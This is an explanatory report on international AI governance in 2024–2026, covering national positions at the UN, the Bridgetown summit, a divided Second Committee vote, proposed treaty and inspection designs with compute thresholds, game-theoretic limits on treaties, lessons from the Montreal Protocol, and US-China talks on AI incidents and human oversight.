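In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. But in September 2025 the Trump administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He repeated the point in New Delhi in February 2026 and argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*).

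The US administration believes that international bodies favour burdensome regulation and foreign cultural agendas, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. It would rather set standards by exporting American technology, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In June 2026, State Department official Jacob Helberg called for "innovation sovereignty", meaning that free-market countries should create good conditions for inventors and companies instead of trying to build every part of the technology themselves (Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

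The American position has some support in the economics of public goods. American companies would bear much of the cost of slower development, while most of the governments voting on it would bear little. But American models could also harm those governments' citizens, who cannot vote in American elections.

#### China

China wants the UN to be the main place for governing AI. It is open to international oversight within that framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that countries should give equal weight to development and security, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. In 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored China's General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

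The UN also suits China's interests. Most members are developing countries, and many of them want affordable technology, which Chinese companies can sell. Supporting oversight in principle also requires little of China until someone proposes inspecting a Chinese laboratory. Still, Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" was out of step even with Xi Jinping.

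#### Europe

European governments stress human rights and control over the most advanced systems. In Geneva the European Union called for AI "grounded in international human rights law", as did Australia and Uruguay. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statements from Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN.

France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on advanced AI on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the council's first meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Bengio warned of a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke. France's foreign minister said that AI capabilities should develop no faster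 than people's ability to understand, assess and control them. Kratsios replied that rapid progress was no reason for a pause. The same week, Ireland's prime minister endorsed a joint declaration calling for greater oversight of advanced models (NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026)).

The EU already has an AI law, so similar global rules would cost European companies little and would bring their foreign competitors under comparable obligations.

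#### The Global South

Developing countries have talked most about access. They want computing power, training and a say in the rules, and many fear AI will widen the gap between rich and poor. EJIL: Talk! describes universal access as the one theme from Geneva that could lead to real commitments. It also reports that speakers had little to offer on where governments should deal with risks to peace and security.

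Access to computing power could help to supply the public good of AI safety. A country with its own specialists and computers is better able to test the AI it imports and to find weaknesses in its public systems before an AI agent does. The access itself is not a public good, because an hour of chip time used by one university is unavailable to others.

### November 2026

Barbados addressed both the control of advanced AI and access to it when it hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, which ended on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep advanced AI under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips, which governments, companies and philanthropies would fund together. The summit's Call to Action asked for more investment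 in the Global South's AI capacity. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms".

At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to produce a framework within a year for managing AI risks. He wanted credible, independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that he considered international oversight necessary for humanity to keep control of the technology.

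A year is short but not impossible, since governments negotiated the 1992 climate convention in about fifteen months, partly by leaving out binding emissions cuts. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to press for his deadline.

The next day, at the Security Council, he called for common minimum standards for the most advanced systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, as Xinhua reports. He also said that AI companies should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. The debate was about resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change, and Guterres repeated his opposition to "killer robots" (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). India called for human oversight of AI in war but also said that AI could help the UN anticipate crises (Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use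 During Armed Conflicts* (2026)). The council could in theory make binding demands, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto them.

#### The vote in the Second Committee

That week the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The committee handles economic and development questions and includes every member state. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release, reports that Russia introduced the text. The draft would have the Assembly endorse the UN as a forum where governments can discuss civilian AI and development, and it also deals with support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

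Western governments objected to the details and the process more than to the general idea. The United States said the draft favoured certain technologies and approaches. The European Union, for which Ireland spoke, complained that the text went back on something members had already agreed and tried to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed the subject there. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus.

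Russia answered that the text did not duplicate any existing process. Its delegate, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result as a victory over Western opposition in an interview with Russian state media (Sputnik, *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). He said that AI should not be the monopoly of chosen states or companies and that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free of their "diktat" (Vesti). Two months earlier, another Russian diplomat had told the Security Council that each state should decide how to keep AI under human control. These positions are compatible because wider access to AI would not require Russia to accept outside supervision.

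Developing countries voted in different ways, so the vote did not divide simply between rich and poor. Cuba said that developing countries needed a real part in creating AI and setting its rules. Mexico voted for the draft but asked members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Paraguay voted against it. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the 2027 dialogue.

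The vote also does not mean that support for the UN's work on AI has collapsed since the consensus of August 2025. The European Union had backed the panel and the dialogue and still wanted them to succeed. Many governments may have been reluctant to support any Russian text while the war in Ukraine continued. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's drafts in December, and even if it adopts this one, the resolution will not be binding.

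## Proposed treaties and institutions for AI

Nothing the United Nations has adopted on AI requires governments to admit inspectors or stop projects. Researchers have proposed institutions that might, most of them modelled on existing bodies for climate science, nuclear power, aviation and physics. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early survey of the options. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews later proposals and adds a treaty of its own, under which governments would halt work on models that auditors found too dangerous.

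### A scientific assessment body

Ho and colleagues propose a commission of experts that would try to agree on what advanced AI can do, how dangerous it is and what would reduce the danger. Their main model is the IPCC, the climate panel, which informs governments without telling them what to do. Any state could join. A state that stayed out could still read the reports and would lose only its influence over who wrote them. That makes this the easiest of the five designs to set up, and the UN's scientific panel on AI already does much of this work.

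Such a panel could fail because it has too little research to assess. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent climate assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers, and that research on the risks of advanced AI was sparse by comparison. Politics could also weaken the panel. Broad membership makes it more legitimate but can leave less room for people who know the leading models well, and governments may press their experts for convenient conclusions. Ho and colleagues suspect that a smaller and less official group might keep up better. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain commissioned and Yoshua Bengio chaired, is closer to this approach, although 33 countries contributed to its first edition in January 2025.

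### Inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare what they have, and inspectors compare the records with what they find on site and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. An AI agency could do the same with chips and the data centres that house them. Ho and colleagues also describe milder versions, in which states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or an international body checks only that national regulators are doing their work.

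Most IAEA inspections take place in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 choose which of their civil sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China and demand the most from them, because the most dangerous projects would probably be there, but these two countries are also the best able to refuse.

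Most suppliers will not sell reactors or fuel to a country that has not accepted nuclear inspection, which gives countries a reason to accept it. Chip suppliers could set a similar condition for AI inspection. This would work well against a country that imports all its chips, less well against China, which makes some of its own, and hardly at all against the United States, which designs the best ones.

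Inspectors can also look in the wrong place. In Iraq, they visited the sites the government had declared and missed a secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then sought wider access, but that could not stop a state from leaving the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Certification of countries

Robert Trager, who co-wrote the 2023 survey, led a separate proposal for an International AI Organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the government's rules met international standards. To keep its certificate, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

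Aviation already uses market access to enforce international standards. In 2021 the US aviation regulator found that its Mexican counterpart no longer met the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and it barred Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its safety rating in 2023. The restriction put pressure on Mexico because the American market is large, and it would have achieved little if Mexican airlines had flown mainly at home.

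Any state that regulated its developers properly could join. Staying out would hurt a small country that sells AI services abroad much more than one with a huge domestic market. The trade limits would also be hard to enforce, because anyone can download a model with published weights, whereas a government can refuse to let an airliner land. Governments might pass good laws and not enforce them, or use certificates to shut out foreign competitors.

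### Joint safety research

Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, with its own computers and engineers, and access to leading AI models under agreements with developers. They expect Britain, the United States and other governments worried about the risks to start it and admit more members later. A state outside the project could still use its published findings, so it would miss out only on a share in any commercial inventions and the training of its scientists.

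The project's weak point is access to models, because developers would be handing their most valuable property to researchers from several countries, who might copy it or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues point out that some work needs much less access. Researchers can design tests by querying a model as a customer would, and those who study a model's internal workings need its weights but can often use an older model. The project might also draw safety researchers away from companies where they can influence new models directly.

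ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows that rivals can do research together, but that progress may be slow. China, Russia, the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start operating the reactor in 2016. In 2024 the ITER organisation postponed the start of research to 2034.

### A treaty that halts development at a risk threshold

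Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Public bodies would test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If the public auditors judged the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian projects, and it would need both the United States and China to join.

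Its proponents measure computing in operations, the individual arithmetic steps chips perform in training. They disagree widely about where to set the limit. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10²¹ operations, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Trager's group 10²⁴ and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The table converts these figures into Nvidia H100 chips, assuming each runs at 40 per cent of its top speed.

| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | H100s needed to reach it in a month |
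|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager's group | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | 100,000 |

The lowest limit would cover thousands of university groups, while the highest would cover only a few companies. Any fixed limit also becomes looser over time. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about an eighth as many in two years. Governments would therefore revise the limit every year under some proposals and every few months under others.

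Deciding when to halt is harder than deciding whom to test. Britain's AI Security Institute acknowledges that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, explains that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help anyone make a weapon, but one that passes may not help much either. He suggests more persuasive tests, such as a controlled trial of whether novices with access to the model do better than those without it. Miotti and Wasil would instead require the developer to prove that its system is safe. American nuclear regulators expect a new reactor to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year, but nobody can calculate such a figure for an advanced AI model.

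The design relies on each government to judge its own companies, because few would let foreigners examine a leading model closely. An American institute might therefore have to stop an American company while a Chinese rival carried on. Neither the British institute nor its American counterpart currently has the legal power to stop a company. The treaty also does little to discourage countries from staying out, and Scholefield and colleagues rely on trade and shared benefits to do that.

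### How inspectors could check

Most verification plans start with chips because inspectors can count them, unlike ideas. Chipmakers would report every sale, owners every transfer, and a registry would record each chip's identity. If factories had shipped 5 million advanced chips and owners could account for 4.8 million, inspectors would know that 200,000 were missing, though not where they were. In a month, 200,000 H100s could complete two training runs at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

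The next task is to find the data centres. With cooling and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of them uses 150 megawatts, enough for roughly 125,000 American homes. Satellites can detect the buildings and the heat they give off, and electricity companies know where the power goes. But neither satellite images nor electricity records show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Companies that rent out computing power could help by reporting who their customers are and how much computing power each one uses.

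Inspectors would need training records to learn what the chips did. A developer could save copies of a model as training proceeds and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that any later change to a copy could be detected. Inspectors would then repeat some stages of training, chosen at random, and compare the results with the saved copies. If the developer had falsified 50 stages out of 1,000, repeating 50 stages chosen at random would catch at least one false stage about 93 per cent of the time. Inspectors would also have to check that the declared work accounted for all the time the chips were running, because a secret training run would leave no records to sample.

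Governments will worry that inspectors might be spies. Ho and colleagues suggest automated monitoring, which could check a large training run without revealing its details. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed similar equipment for nuclear inspections. It could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium while showing the inspector only a yes or no, but the governments never put it into use. With AI monitoring, each side would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the equipment, which is harder when the country being inspected supplies the chips.

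By 2026, engineers had built several pieces of such a system, but no government had assembled them into one.

| Step | Built or tested | Only designed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | National export licences; optional Nvidia software that estimates a chip's location | An international registry |
| Monitoring data centres | Researchers' satellite surveys; the American licence rule on large-scale remote access | Visits by international inspectors |
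| Inspecting training records | Experiments with small language models | Checks on a leading developer's training run |
| Protecting secrets | Chips that encrypt data while processing it | Equipment that rival governments both trust |

Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible source of evidence, followed by remote sensing, then inspections, then controls inside the chips. These controls may require owners to modify or replace millions of chips already in use.

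Small projects would be the hardest to find. A thousand H100s need only 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could supply. A developer could split its work between sites, or do much of it after the main training run, where some definitions of the threshold don't count it. It could also use smuggled chips. If the 140,000 chips that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 were all as fast as an H100, they could perform more than 10²⁶ operations within a month.

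Imperfect methods of detecting cheating can be useful in combination. Suppose counting chips, monitoring power use and hearing from informants each have an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing a cheat in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent, just above the one in four that Harstad's rule requires for a fairly patient government.

### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

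Verification lets states detect cheating but does not give them a reason to join an agreement. Barrett's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016) explains why promises alone rarely achieve much when many states must contribute.

Suppose each of 100 states can give up 1 unit of benefit to provide 0.4 units to every state, including itself. No state will act alone, because it would give up 1 unit and get back only 0.4. Three states can do better together, since each would give up 1 unit and get back 1.2. None of them will leave, because the other two would then get back only 0.8 each and would stop contributing too. A fourth state has no reason to join, as it already benefits without contributing. The treaty therefore has three members and delivers 3 per cent of the possible gain.

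If each state's effort gives every state a benefit of only 0.015, the treaty needs 67 members before taking part is worthwhile. This larger treaty produces less than a third as much net benefit as the treaty with three members. Agreements that depend on promises are rarely both deep and broad.

A small treaty may be enough for advanced AI, since few states can build the most capable systems, though it is a poor result for the climate, where emissions come from everywhere. In the model, two states can sustain a treaty if each state's own effort brings it benefits worth more than half the cost of that effort. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore depend on whether both fear the danger enough to meet that condition.

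Barrett also finds that states cooperate more easily when they know the exact threshold for catastrophe. Suppose each of ten states loses 1 by holding back and 5 in a disaster, which is certain unless all ten hold back. If the other nine hold back, a state that breaks ranks saves 1 but loses 5, so it holds back too. But if the number of states that must hold back is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, breaking ranks adds only a 10 per cent chance of disaster, an expected loss of 0.5, so the state gains by doing it. A limit of 10²⁵ operations is legally clear, but nobody knows whether the danger starts there.

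### What the Montreal Protocol changed

The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by changing what each state stood to gain. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the agreement in 1987, every UN member later ratified it, and the world had phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 2010.

The example with 100 states and a benefit of 0.4 shows how the ban on trade with non-members worked. Suppose a state loses 0.02 for each trading partner on the other side of the ban. The first state to join would lose almost all its trade and gain little, so it would stay out. Once 65 states have joined, the next has 34 partners outside and 65 inside. Joining reduces its trade losses by 0.62, slightly more than the net 0.6 it loses by making the effort, so it joins. Each new member gives the remaining states a stronger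 incentive to join.

To get past that tipping point, the protocol took effect only after at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Early signatories therefore did not risk acting alone. In 1990 richer members agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, and China and India joined over the next two years. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making the old chemicals, and it could sell its customers the substitutes.

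The Montreal Protocol had a relatively easy task because the United States, the leading producer of the chemicals it restricted, stood to gain even by acting alone. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion, and that acting alone would still bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion.

AI meets some of the same conditions:

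- **Trade limits:** Chips give exporters strong leverage over most countries, but less over China and almost none over the United States.
- **Funds for poorer states:** Richer countries could offer computing time and training, which would cost little compared with what their companies spend on AI.
- **Cheap substitutes:** These are mostly missing. Specialised systems can replace general ones for some tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but no known design offers all the benefits of a leading model without the danger.
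- **A participation threshold:** This would be easy to meet. By Epoch AI's incomplete count in 2025, the United States and China together had about nine-tenths of the capacity in large AI clusters.

The lack of a substitute is the most serious gap, because a government that limits AI gives up something it wants. Research that made powerful systems reliably controllable would help fill this gap.

### Objections to the designs

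An agency that could inspect every large data centre and stop any project would hold enormous power. Some proposals go further and would let only an international laboratory build the most capable models, which would make that laboratory's managers more powerful than most governments. Scholefield and colleagues avoid the worst of this concentration of power by giving no exemption to an international laboratory and leaving enforcement to states. The IAEA is similarly limited, since it can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot close a reactor. Power over AI is already concentrated in a few companies, as supporters can point out, but this does not show that an international body would be easier to hold to account.

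Treaty negotiators may also take years to write rules for models that developers replace within months. Ho and colleagues suggest relying on faster expert bodies and letting a small group of states deal with urgent risks first. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds every member without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty could let members adjust a computing threshold in the same way, though the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto.

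Defence ministries' main objection to an AI treaty is that the other side could cheat. The history of arms control partly supports them. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors confirmed the destruction of 2,692 missiles, but in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned one, and the treaty ended in 2019. A violation did not undo the earlier benefits, and the United States could start building missiles again. Countries in an AI treaty would have less time to respond to cheating if a secret project could gain a decisive lead in months. Such a treaty would therefore be better suited to a period when both sides are still some distance from being able to gain a lead that quickly.

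Countries without leading developers would have to follow rules that others wrote. Ho and colleagues propose a public-private partnership that would obtain advanced AI and supply it to poorer countries, much as Gavi does with vaccines. They admit that access alone may help little where electricity, training and local businesses are lacking, and that sharing a general-purpose model may also spread its dangerous uses. They suggest requiring members to follow safety rules. Countries have less reason to accept that requirement if they can get AI elsewhere. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

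### Everyone or the two leading powers

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues for a universal system centred on the United Nations. The conference is based in China, and the report's two leaders came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge. The report argues that national rules cannot contain a technology that crosses borders, and that export controls reflect a "zero-sum game mindset" that makes cooperation harder. As evidence, it cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, though some of that increase may come from greater press attention.

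A universal agreement has more legitimacy and leaves a reckless developer fewer places to relocate. But it gives many governments a say over a technology they do not control, and it tends to be shallow, like the treaties in Barrett's model. An agreement between two states is easier to negotiate and can place greater demands on each. Ho and colleagues warn that a club may find it harder to enlist others later, since newcomers had no part in writing the rules. The two forms could be used in sequence, with the United States and China limiting the most capable systems first and other countries later agreeing not to host projects that evade those limits.

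Other researchers think any treaty is unrealistic for now. Scholefield and colleagues cite several who would rather strengthen the existing mix of summits, technical standards and voluntary codes. That would at least get officials used to working together, but a voluntary code does not remove a government's fear that its rival will carry on.

### The American and Chinese talks in late 2026

The United States and China sent mismatched delegations to their first official talks on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

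The talks resumed at a higher level in 2026. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents, but he kept chip controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

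Less than a week later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House therefore meant AI in general, not only systems more capable than people. It promised to hold the next exchange by November.

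On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the U.S.-China AI dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

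Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This agreement is broader than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons but vaguer, since a person who approves a strike after a few seconds is still involved. Neither country can easily check whether the other complies.

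An incident channel requires much less of the two governments than a limit on development would. Each gains from learning quickly about a runaway agent, and neither has to slow its own work. But the channel works only if the government being called answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

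A treaty based on computing power would also bring back the subject Bessent left out. China would have to declare chips it may have obtained in violation of American controls, and the United States would have to let outsiders count the chips that give it its lead.
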